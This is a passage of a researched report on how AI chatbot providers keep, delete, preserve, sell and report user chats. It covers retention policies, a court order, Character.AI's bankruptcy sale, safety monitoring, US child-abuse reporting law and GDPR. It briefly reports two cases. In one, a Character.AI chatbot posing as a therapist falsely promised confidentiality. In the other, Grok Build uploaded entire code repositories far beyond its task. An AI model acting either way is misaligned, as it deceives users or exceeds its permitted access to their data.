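Most chatbot providers promise to erase a chat within about 30 days of the user deleting it. The promise has exceptions for chats that somebody has rated, reviewed or flagged, and a court order or a bankruptcy can override it for all users. The evidence here covers chats and uploads, not pictures from the web, and comes mostly from the companies' own policies. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has deleted what it promised to.

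### One chat in four states

How long a provider keeps the message from Ruth, the island teacher, depends on whether she leaves it in her history, deletes it or rates the reply, and on whether safety software flags it as violating the provider's rules.

The table gives the companies' published retention periods as of early December 2026. OpenAI's come from *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its *Europe privacy policy*, Anthropic's from *How long do you store my data?*, Google's from its Gemini notice, Meta's from its *Privacy Policy*, and xAI's from its published answers to consumers' questions (xAI, 2025). "Not stated" means that these documents give no period.

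| Company | Saved | Deleted | Rated by the user | Flagged as a violation | Date of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days, unless already de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons | Not stated | Longer, with no limit given | November 2026 (help page); 24 August 2026 (Europe policy) |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes it; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 30 days | 5 years | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Help page undated; privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026 |
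| Google | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Not stated; up to 3 years if a reviewer has seen it | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 years if reviewed; some data longer, with no limit given | 29 June 2026 |
| Meta | No fixed period | Not stated | Not stated | Longer, with no limit given | 16 December 2025 |
| xAI | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days, unless de-identified or needed for safety, security or legal reasons | Not stated | Longer, with no limit given | 12 May 2025 |

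Meta decides how long to keep information "on a case-by-case basis". In its instructions for deleting assistant chats, Meta tells users that the chats will disappear from their history but sets no deadline for erasing them from its systems. xAI's answers are the oldest of these documents, but its May 2026 privacy policy contains the same 30-day limit, according to ConductAtlas' *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days*.

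Suppose Ruth sent her message on 1 December 2026, and each period started that day. If she deleted it the same evening, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would normally erase it by 31 December. If she had sent it to Claude and pressed thumbs-up, Anthropic could keep it until December 2031. If Claude's safety software had flagged it, Anthropic could keep the text until December 2028 and the software's scores for the chat until December 2033. If she had sent it to Gemini and a reviewer had read it, Google could keep it until December 2029, even if she deleted it that evening.

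Keeping flagged chats longer prevents people who broke the rules from deleting the evidence, and it preserves evidence that wrongly accused people can use in an appeal. But safety software also flags innocent people. Anthropic could keep a survivor's account of her abuse for two years, and a score marking it as a possible violation for seven years.

### What deleting a chat leaves behind

OpenAI's exception for de-identified copies matters most to people who allow training. OpenAI doesn't tell users when it makes such a copy, so Ruth can't know whether she deleted her chat in time to prevent one.

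Anthropic makes a stronger promise that it won't use a chat in future training once the user has deleted it, although it keeps de-identified copies for up to five years. To do this, it must be able to match a deleted chat to its copy or check for deletions before each training run. Anthropic doesn't explain on its help page which method it uses, or whether it also deletes the copy within 30 days.

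Files can also outlast the chats they were sent in. ChatGPT can save uploads separately in areas called Library and Space, and deleting a conversation doesn't delete those copies. The woman who photographed the lump in her breast might delete the chat and leave the photograph in her account. Any file she had added to a project would stay until she deleted the file or the project.

In ChatGPT's business workspaces, the organisation can set the retention period, and its administrators may be able to read what employees write. If Ruth had used an account from her school, the school could have decided how long to keep her message about the head teacher, and someone there might have been able to read it.

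A temporary chat avoids some of these problems. OpenAI keeps one for up to 30 days, xAI deletes its version within 30 days, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) describes a mode in which Meta does not save the conversation and cannot read it. Of these options, that would protect Ruth best, but it would also leave Meta with no record to review if someone misused the chatbot. Business customers and providers argued over this conflict between privacy and misuse review for much of 2026.

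### A court order to keep what users had deleted

The New York Times is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train models. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have erased, including those that users had deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as companies that used OpenAI's API, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing.

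Courts make such orders so that neither side destroys evidence. If ChatGPT had reproduced a Times article for someone who later deleted the chat, that chat might have helped the newspaper's case. OpenAI called this speculation and argued that a demand to preserve all of its models' output was far too broad. OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit, so its account of the newspaper's reasons isn't neutral, but its complaint about breadth is strong. The order covered millions of conversations that had nothing to do with journalism. For example, if a user deleted a chat about her miscarriage that June, a copy still remained.

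OpenAI stored the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and said it could use them only to meet legal obligations. Its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. As of 22 October, OpenAI still held some data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it, but it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It promised not to give the remaining data to the newspaper or the court "at this time".

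The preservation order did not cover customers on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans. It also did not affect customers whose data OpenAI never stored, since there was nothing to preserve. This second group was safer, because a judge could have extended the order to the Enterprise and Edu plans.

Other companies warn users that the same could happen to them. In its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, xAI says a court order would make it keep information longer than usual. Meta reserves the right to preserve information for an extended time in response to legal requests. So a 30-day deletion promise applies only when nobody with legal power objects. It is still useful, because chats a company has already erased can't be obtained in a later lawsuit.

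### What happened to Character.AI's chats

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that young users treated its chatbots as friends, therapists and romantic partners. According to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell all or nearly all of its assets. These included users' conversations.

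anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. The clause, which ConductAtlas reproduces, allows the company to disclose "certain information" when it sells assets or part of its business. Few users probably thought of this while chatting. In a test by two consumer groups, one of the service's chatbots posed as a therapist and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) takes the quotation from a court filing by state attorneys general.

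On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman is an independent adviser who tells the court which data a company can sell and on what terms. Thirty-nine states and Washington, D.C., also asked for one. Three days later the judge declined to require one but encouraged the company to consider it.

By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Harrison Dupré also reports that the company tried to hide who was behind one bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, formed in Delaware on 13 November. The judge made the company name the backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors.

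Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI's website, apps, brand and AI models. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million. About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. The court still has to approve the sale.

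Character.AI says that users' data will move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. This meets the attorneys general's most serious objection if the company can tell who is under 18, but the chats of a 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth may still be transferred. The promise also doesn't cover what the models have already learned. Jones argues that the court should have paused the sale until it knew how the company had built its models, because they may derive from data the company had no right to collect. If minors' chats helped train the models, the buyer would benefit from those chats even without receiving minors' accounts.

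In 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved a comparable sale, allowing the genetic-testing company 23andMe to sell its business over the objections of several states. But that court had an ombudsman's recommendations to consider, and some states had negotiated conditions with the buyer.

Approval doesn't exempt a buyer from privacy law, which limits how long and for what purposes companies may store personal data. Spencer Fane, an American law firm, warns that the buyer may still face enforcement if the original collection or the transfer broke that law. The firm adds that a failed company's privacy policy almost certainly didn't tell users that a competitor might train a model on their data.

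Other providers have clauses like Character.AI's. OpenAI's policy for Europe allows it to pass personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy, and Meta may, where the law allows, give information to a new owner if it sells part of its business. Neither company is about to fail, but most users never clear their history, so a company that keeps chats until users delete them builds up years of conversations that a buyer could later acquire.

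### Why Anthropic began storing business customers' data

Some businesses pay for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms want it because they handle other people's confidential information. Without such an agreement, Anthropic deletes data sent through its API within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. The same exceptions of two and seven years apply to flagged chats.

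On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5, which was on general release, and Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to approved partners. It began requiring 30 days' storage for all use of these models, including by customers who reached them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

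Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps chats because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An espionage or extortion campaign may consist of hundreds of small tasks, none of which looks alarming alone, and software that checks each request and then discards it can't connect them. Anthropic also cites stolen accounts. A thief using a bank's login may send ordinary-looking requests that can be detected only as a change from the bank's usual pattern.

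The company added protections for the stored data. Its staff can't read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after software flags it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

Customers still objected. Many in regulated industries couldn't use the new models with sensitive material, and Microsoft restricted the models' use inside the company, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

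Their objection would apply even if they trusted Anthropic, because any stored copy can leak, as the ChatGPT users' images did from OpenAI's internal systems. A court can also demand the copy, or a later owner can use it for a new purpose. The provider may even store material that the customer never meant to send. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was copying customers' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed. Elon Musk promised to delete everything. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) notes that it remained unclear how customers could verify the deletion.

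### Two attempts to monitor without holding the data

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on servers that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious it is, but its staff don't see the text. A customer can share the text to appeal.

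Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards at the start of September, after consulting more than 100 customers. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of recent activity, and the customer can keep the records of that activity in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Warnings go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer therefore has to find people to do that work.

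Both designs deal well with the risks of a provider holding a copy of users' chats. If a bank's logs sit in the bank's own account, a breach at OpenAI or Anthropic exposes far less, and neither company has a ready supply of text to train on, sell or hand to a court. But The Stack stresses that customers must still store data for Anthropic's software to examine, so a firm that previously kept nothing now has a log that can leak and that a court can demand.

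The designs probably preserve most of the safety benefit too. Software can compare a customer's requests over days or weeks, which the older system couldn't do. It may do less well when someone spreads an attack over accounts at several companies, because no single customer's storage would hold all the pieces. Neither announcement explains how the software would connect them.

Another weak point is that the customer may be dishonest. Warning the bank makes sense when a thief has stolen its login, but much less when the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI's design provides for this by giving OpenAI a limited signal it can act on. Anthropic's announcement explains what the customer receives when software flags something, but not what Anthropic learns.

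When the companies announced these systems, OpenAI was testing its own with early customers and planned to begin a wider release in September, along with a technical paper. Anthropic planned to release its system in phases from the autumn. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, in November 30 days' storage was still the default for its strongest models, including the new Claude Fable 5.2. In the meantime, eligible customers could have zero data retention for their own internal applications, but Anthropic could withdraw it.

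That condition matters to people who confide in apps. A therapy service that offers Claude to the public isn't using it internally, so Anthropic might still keep its users' conversations for 30 days, though some products built on Claude may extend the option to their own business customers. If the service moved to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its own staff would open flagged conversations instead of Anthropic's. Some users might prefer that, but others might not, because someone at a small company is more likely to know them.

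Willing also advises buyers to ask exactly what "zero" covers, since a provider may discard prompts and still keep safety signals or records of who used the service and when. For intimate chats, those records can be revealing even without the messages, for example if they show that an account contacted a miscarriage-support app every night for two weeks.

### The images OpenAI keeps regardless

OpenAI's announcement promises that staff can't review these customers' content, but a footnote makes an exception for images its software flags as possible CSAM. OpenAI keeps those images for manual review and reporting, even under zero data retention, citing its legal duty to report such material.

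OpenAI has little choice but to keep images that its software flags as abuse. If it discarded every image as soon as the model had answered, nobody could check whether the software was right, and the police would receive a report with no picture. An exemption for paying customers would also make business accounts attractive to offenders. Software can recognise a known abuse image from a single upload, so the case for keeping these images doesn't depend on the need to detect patterns over time.

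The exception applies as soon as a picture is flagged, before anyone has confirmed what it shows. A children's hospital might use OpenAI's API to help doctors describe rashes, and choose zero data retention so that nobody outside the hospital would see its patients. A classifier is likely to flag photographs like these by mistake. A reviewer at OpenAI may then look at a sick child's body, as a reviewer at Google did when a father photographed his son for the doctor. OpenAI doesn't say in the footnote how long it keeps a picture once a reviewer has cleared it, or how many pictures it keeps this way.

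The footnote covers only images, not written descriptions of abuse, so a survivor's account that reaches OpenAI through a service with zero data retention shouldn't reach a reviewer under this exception. In its announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic promises that no one at the company needs to review flagged content, and doesn't mention CSAM. Anthropic has the same American reporting duty, so it would need a similar exception for any images it detects itself.

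## What must a provider do when it finds child sexual abuse material?

American law requires a provider that discovers CSAM to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, preserve the evidence securely for a year and let as few employees as possible see it. The law doesn't require the provider to look for CSAM. As worded, these rules apply both to pictures that users upload and to pictures that a company finds in data copied from the web. NCMEC's counts of AI-related reports combine both sources.

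### What triggers a report

*Reporting requirements of providers*, section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires a provider to report "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to one of a list of crimes, which includes producing, distributing and possessing CSAM. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (REPORT Act, 2024) added sex trafficking of children and enticement, which means persuading a child into sexual activity, to the list. If the facts show only that someone may be planning a CSAM offence, the provider may report them but doesn't have to.

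If a man uploads an abuse picture to a chatbot, the provider must report it. If he writes that he has been messaging a thirteen-year-old and wants help persuading her to meet him for sex, the provider must report that too, although there is no picture. A sexual story about an invented child doesn't trigger the duty, because the American definition of CSAM covers only visual material. If a man confesses to having abused his niece, section 2258A doesn't clearly require a report unless he took pictures, paid for sex or enticed her online, because the general crimes of sexually abusing a child are not among those it lists.

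Read literally, the statute also has the odd result of covering survivors' own accounts of their abuse. A woman who tells a chatbot that her uncle photographed her abuse when she was nine has given the provider facts about an apparent production offence, and the statute has no exception for victims' accounts or old crimes. A provider could argue that it has no actual knowledge until an employee reads the chat, but safety software may well flag her account and send it to an employee.

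The statute doesn't define "actual knowledge", so it is unclear whether a software match that nobody has reviewed is enough. If it is, a company must report every match, including false alarms, which is roughly how Amazon treated its matches. If it isn't, a company could avoid the duty to report by never reviewing what its software flags.

It can be hard to tell whether a realistic AI-generated picture is illegal. According to Mai and colleagues, the Supreme Court held in 2002 that wholly synthetic imagery is protected speech unless it is obscene or shows an actual, identifiable child. Under section 2252A of the U.S. Code, *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography*, a defendant has a defence if nobody used a real minor to produce the picture, unless it is an altered picture of an identifiable child. The section leaves open whether a picture counts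 as produced "using" a real minor if the model that made it was trained on photographs of real children. A provider usually can't tell how someone made a picture. Its duty to report covers any apparent violation, so the safe course is to report the picture even if a defence might apply.

### Which companies have to report

Section 2258A applies to a "provider", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* limits to electronic communication services and remote computing services. Electronic communication services are, roughly, services that let people send and receive messages. The U.S. Code defines remote computing services as those that offer the public "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic network, and neither definition mentions AI.

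A public chatbot fits the second description well, since it takes in a user's file, processes it and usually stores it. Amazon and xAI seem to agree, as both acknowledged obligations under section 2258A in letters to the Senate (Amazon, 2026; Fernández, 2026).

An organisation that only gathers data is harder to classify. Publishing a list of web links, as LAION did, does not involve storing or processing anything for the public, so LAION would probably fall outside the definition even if it were American. Hugging Face, which hosted the list, stores files for the public, so it is probably covered.

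The duty to report depends on the provider's knowledge of "any facts or circumstances", and nothing in the text of the law requires that a user supplied the file. So a company such as OpenAI, which both gathers data and runs a public service, should report an abuse image it finds in its pretraining data just as it would report an upload. A start-up that trains a model on scraped pictures and has not yet opened a service to the public may have no such duty. Kale and colleagues write that AI developers and AI providers both have reporting and retention obligations under American law, which is true of the large companies but goes further than the definition of a provider supports.

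The U.S. Code's *Use to combat child pornography of technical elements* (2021), section 2258C, lets NCMEC share hashes from CyberTipline reports with providers, solely to help them stop online exploitation. A dataset maker outside the definition of a provider would need another source of hashes, as LAION did when it used lists from Britain and Canada.

A provider also can't keep what it finds. Knowingly possessing CSAM carries up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the picture shows a child under twelve. Accidentally downloading an abuse image in a collection of a billion is not a crime, because possession has to be knowing, but a company can't claim ignorance once somebody discovers the picture. Section 2252A offers a defence to a person with fewer than three images who promptly destroys them or reports them to a law enforcement agency, and lets nobody else see them. A start-up that found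 twelve images in its dataset couldn't use that defence. Prosecutors would be unlikely to charge it if it deleted and reported all twelve, but its lawyers could offer little reassurance beyond that.

Foreign companies are generally not part of the reporting system unless they choose to join. According to NCMEC, 23% of the companies registered with the CyberTipline are foreign firms that signed up voluntarily.

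### How little a report has to contain

A provider must give NCMEC its own contact details and report the facts that triggered the duty. It may add the user's email address, the IP address (a number that can show roughly where someone connected to the internet), the time of the upload, the picture and the complete conversation. The statute leaves these additions to "the sole discretion of the provider". In a letter to NCMEC, Grassley quoted NCMEC's statement that no law sets what information a report must include.

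When a chatbot provider reports a picture, the police need the conversation too. Without it, they can't tell whether the user wanted to alter the picture, asked for a caption or was trying to find out how to report it. If someone uses an app built on another company's model, the model's developer may receive the picture but know only who made the app, and so have little to report.

Section 2258A also expressly does not require a provider to monitor its users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for CSAM. Nor does a provider that gets hashes from NCMEC have to use them. A reasonable argument for this restraint is that a legal duty to scan might turn companies into agents of the government, whose searches the Constitution restricts. But a company can therefore legally choose never to scan, and it will then have little to report.

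The argument is weaker for pictures copied from the open web, which are not private messages. Senators have proposed a bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models. Its press release, as Pfefferkorn noted, relied on the misread report totals. Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to make developers disclose whether they filtered their training data for CSAM, and cite the European Commission and Australia's online safety regulator as examples. Such a rule would at least show whether a company that reported no CSAM had looked for it.

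A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or $600,000 if it has fewer. For each later failure, the maximum rises to $1 million for the larger providers and $850,000 for the smaller ones. Before 2024, the maximums were $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for a later one. A large provider that deliberately ignored 100 cases could now be fined up to $99.85 million. Section 2258A sets no fine for a report that is nearly empty or wrong, so a cautious company has a strong reason to file too many reports and little legal reason to make them useful.

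### Keeping the evidence for a year

After a provider completes a report, it must preserve the report's contents for a year. It must also keep other files that are reasonably accessible and may give context about the material or the person. If a provider reports an abuse picture on 2 March 2026 and the user who uploaded it deletes the chat that evening, the provider must still keep the picture, and probably the rest of the conversation, until 2 March 2027, whatever it promises about deleting chats.

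Providers used to have to preserve the material for only 90 days, so a detective who opened a report in its fourth month might have found the evidence gone. The REPORT Act extended the period to a year and let providers keep the material longer, with no upper limit, if their purpose is to prevent the online sexual exploitation of children.

That is a problem for people whom a provider has reported by mistake. Section 2258A does not require the provider to delete an innocent photograph when the year is up, or earlier if the police find no crime. The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* (section 2258B) requires permanent destruction only when a law enforcement agency asks for it. Other privacy laws or the company's own promises may require more.

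While the provider holds the material, it must store it in a secure place that follows security guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It may give employees only the access they need to preserve the material, and it must minimise how many of them see the pictures. A contractor who comes across a suspected abuse picture while rating chatbot answers therefore shouldn't send a colleague a copy for a second opinion.

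The same limit keeps the pictures away from staff who train models, even if they want to build a better detector. The REPORT Act lets a company keep the pictures longer in order to prevent exploitation, but the restriction on access still applies. The company may disclose the reported pictures only to NCMEC, to certain law enforcement agencies or in response to legal process, so it may not send them to another AI company or to a maker of detection tools.

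In return, section 2258B protects a provider and its staff from lawsuits and criminal charges over reporting and preservation. They lose that protection if they act with malice, commit intentional misconduct, recklessly risk physical injury or act for a purpose unrelated to those duties. These exceptions don't include honest mistakes, so the father whom Google reported for photographing his son's symptoms would probably have had little chance of winning damages for the report. He might have had a better argument about his closed account, since closing an account is neither reporting nor preservation.

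The REPORT Act also generally protects people shown in CSAM as children, and their parents and lawyers, from criminal charges and lawsuits for sending NCMEC a copy with a report. A fifteen-year-old who uploads a nude picture of herself to a chatbot and asks what to do about a blackmailer has no equivalent protection, and the provider may have to report the picture. The provider can reduce the risk to her by including the whole conversation in its report, because the conversation shows that she is the victim.

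### Who may hold, train on or test with the material

Section 2252A contains no exception for research, training or testing. Kale and colleagues summarise in a table what each group may do, mainly from an American point of view:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Only in narrow cases | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
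| Train models on CSAM | No | Only in narrow cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The last row means that nobody well placed to test a model for this ability is likely to be allowed to. Developers understand their own models but are not allowed to prompt them for abuse images, even to check that they refuse. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test harmless substitutes or avoid such testing. Hotline staff are trained to judge the results but are not allowed to produce the images. The police are allowed to run the test but may lack the money or technical skill.

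A developer that announces its image generator can't produce CSAM is therefore relying on indirect evidence, like that from the experiment with children in glasses.

### Britain's testing defence

The British parliament has tried to solve this problem for England and Wales. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a "technology testing defence", under which the government can authorise organisations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM. The defence also covers intimate images of adults made without consent. Mai and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2026 that the defence was not yet in operation and that they had found no equivalent in American federal or state law.

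Once the defence takes effect, an approved tester could run an image generator before its release, record how often it produced abuse images and tell the developer to fix it. The results would be far better evidence than pictures of children in glasses. But testing would also create new abuse images, some of which might resemble real children, and someone would have to view and destroy them. Allowing only a few approved organisations to do this is a sensible way to limit the harm.

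Kale and colleagues want American policymakers to create a similar secure route for vetted institutions. Mai and colleagues point out that researchers would still have to work out how to publish a weakness without helping offenders, and how to protect themselves from what they see.

The British Act also makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute a program made to produce CSAM. This does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that somebody misuses. Texas prohibits AI systems made solely to produce CSAM, and Tennessee prohibits tools designed for that purpose.

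German prosecutors may be able to go further. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, drawing on the judgement of two public prosecutors, concluded that the person responsible for a model can be criminally liable for supporting a user who generates CSAM with it. German criminal law applies to individuals, so in a company the liable person would be its legal representative. The prosecution would have to prove intent, and a court might consider the model's purpose, how well the company moderated its output and whether the product made sharing easy. An executive who knew that a generator was producing abuse images and left it unfiltered would presumably face much more legal risk than one whose good filter failed once.

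### Why NCMEC's totals changed

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, more than three-quarters of them from five companies. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% to 1.4 million, partly because the REPORT Act had made them compulsory. In more than one in ten company reports, NCMEC couldn't work out where the offence had happened. It named twelve companies with this problem in more than half their reports. Four of them are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Invoke AI (which makes image-generation software), xAI and Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI).

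In the spring of 2026, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* put the number of AI-related reports for 2025 at 1.5 million. By August NCMEC had replaced that figure with "more than 400,000". All the category figures below are minimums:

| What the report concerned | Spring 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of web data | 1.1 million | Not listed |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
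| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate CSAM | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users altering or otherwise using a CSAM file with AI, without a prompt | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | 133,000 | 200,000 |

The total is probably lower because Amazon retracted 1,093,671 reports after its staff found them to be false alarms. Subtracting about 1.1 million from 1.5 million leaves about 400,000. NCMEC gives no explanation on its page, and it isn't clear where NCMEC now counts the 4,376 images that Amazon confirmed.

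NCMEC also doesn't explain why the last row grew. In the earlier version, the categories added up to about 1.43 million, some 70,000 short of the total. In the later version, they add up to about 397,000, which nearly matches the total. The simplest explanation is that NCMEC had left about 70,000 reports out of its categories and then added them to the unclear group.

About half of the remaining AI-related reports don't show how anybody used AI. The 30,000 reports of uploads with text prompts are the closest to chatbot use. The 145,000 reports of uploads without prompts seem closer to the use of image-editing tools, though some may involve pictures that people sent to a chatbot without any text.

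Companies also do a poor job of labelling individual images and videos as AI-generated. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff categorised more than 158,000 reported files that way, while companies had marked only about 11,000. The reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. A social network may not know how a user made a picture, but a company whose own tool generated it usually should.

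### xAI's reports and the Senate inquiry

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, xAI filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025, but at first the police could not act on over 90% of them because they contained so little information about the users. NCMEC met xAI's staff at the company's headquarters, but this did not solve the problem, so it turned to X Corp., which runs Musk's social network X. After X Corp. intervened, xAI resubmitted all its past reports with more information.

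Fernández described the same events more favourably. He wrote that NCMEC sent feedback in late 2025 and that xAI promptly arranged a meeting, resubmitted reports for 28,255 users by 10 January 2026 and rebuilt its software. Every report from 2026 onwards includes IP addresses, along with names, email addresses and phone numbers where xAI has them. The two accounts agree on the outcome, though Fernández didn't say how many reports were unusable. The committee's figures imply more than 120,000, and some suspects may have gone uninvestigated for months.

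xAI had filed another 127,000 reports by 22 April 2026, or more than 1,100 a day, about three times its average for 2025. The rise could reflect more misuse of Grok's image tools, which caused a scandal that January, or better detection, or both. xAI hasn't published figures that would separate them.

Senator Grassley opened his inquiry that April and wrote to Meta, TikTok, Amazon, Snapchat, Discord, xAI, Grindr and Roblox, which together had sent 81% of all reports in 2025. In August the Senate Judiciary Committee published NCMEC's assessment that each company had taken "substantive measures" to improve.

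The inquiry's effect is clearest at TikTok, which had previously told NCMEC that it couldn't commit to a date for fixing its frequent reports of material unrelated to child abuse. In its reply to the inquiry, TikTok promised improvements within 60 days, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire, Prompts Improved Reporting* (2026), and by August it had significantly reduced those reports. Grindr, which had given location information in only 4% of its 2025 reports, resubmitted about 7,000 reports and promised to resubmit 54,000 more.

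The inquiry deserves less credit for the improvements at xAI, because the company had resubmitted its old reports three months before Grassley wrote. xAI has since begun including the prompt when it reports an image that someone made with Grok, a change that matters for AI tools. The law requires none of these improvements, so any of the eight companies could go back to filing reports with little detail and still comply with section 2258A.

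### How many reports each AI company files

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not part of the inquiry. The table gives the latest counts for several AI companies, including Anthropic and Runway. OpenAI's count comes from Pfefferkorn, who took it from the New York Times.

| Company | Period | Reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2025 | More than 135,000 |
| xAI | 1 January to 22 April 2026 | More than 127,000 |
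| OpenAI | January to June 2025 | About 75,000 |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 15,079 |
| Invoke AI | 2025 | 2,838 |
| Runway | 2025 | 516 |

The number of reports a company files depends on how many people use its products, whether they can make pictures with them, how hard the company looks for abuse material, and whether it files one report per picture or per user. xAI's 135,000 reports may cover far fewer people. If all of them concern the 28,255 users whose reports it resubmitted, that is an average of nearly five reports per user.

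A company that files nothing doesn't appear in NCMEC's lists. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC which companies were still not registered or reporting after NCMEC had contacted them, and which of those had AI products that appeared in other people's reports.

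## Which laws limit training on intimate content that is not child abuse material?

Suppose Tom uploads to a chatbot a nude photo that his former partner, Hannah, sent him while they were together. Both are adults, and Tom has never changed his training setting. European data protection law gives Hannah rights over the photo even though she has never used the chatbot. US federal law lets her demand the removal of intimate pictures that someone has published, but it has no general rule against training on unpublished ones.

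These laws cover chats and uploads, and some also cover pictures copied from the web. The main American enforcement cases concern stored photographs, voice recordings and a website, not chatbots, so any prediction of how a court would treat Tom's chat is partly guesswork.

### Can a provider train on the picture in Europe?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, and Britain kept nearly the same rules when it left the EU. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it probably doesn't restrict Tom, but it requires the provider to have a legal basis for everything it does with the picture.

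In its privacy policy for Europe, which also covers Britain, OpenAI cites its contract with the user as its legal basis for answering prompts and "legitimate interests" as its basis for training models. The legitimate interests basis lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Hannah has no contract with OpenAI, so the company would presumably have to rely on legitimate interests even to answer Tom's question about her.

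According to *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, a company that relies on "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data must meet three conditions. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and developing a chatbot can count. It must need the data, which it doesn't if a less intrusive method would work as well. Its interest must also outweigh those of the people whose data it uses.

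A provider would find it hard to show that it needs Hannah's picture, because a chatbot can learn to talk about failed relationships without nude images. The provider could remove the picture and keep the conversation.

The balance of interests also favours Hannah. Regulators should ask what people could reasonably expect, and the EDPB warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy isn't enough by itself to make users expect it. It also cites a 2023 judgment about Meta, in which the EU's highest court doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests given how much of their data the company processed. Hannah had even less reason than Tom to expect training, because he chose to use the service and could have found the setting, while she sent a picture to one man.

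The EDPB lists measures that can tip the balance towards the company. It can offer an opt-out before any training, wait between collecting data and using it so that people have time to object, replace real names with invented ones, and accept deletion requests that the law would let it refuse. Most of these help Tom much more than Hannah, since he controls the opt-out and she doesn't know she has anything to object to.

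### Data about health and sex life

The GDPR prohibits using data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A company needs an exception in addition to its ordinary legal basis, and legitimate interests are not one of the exceptions.

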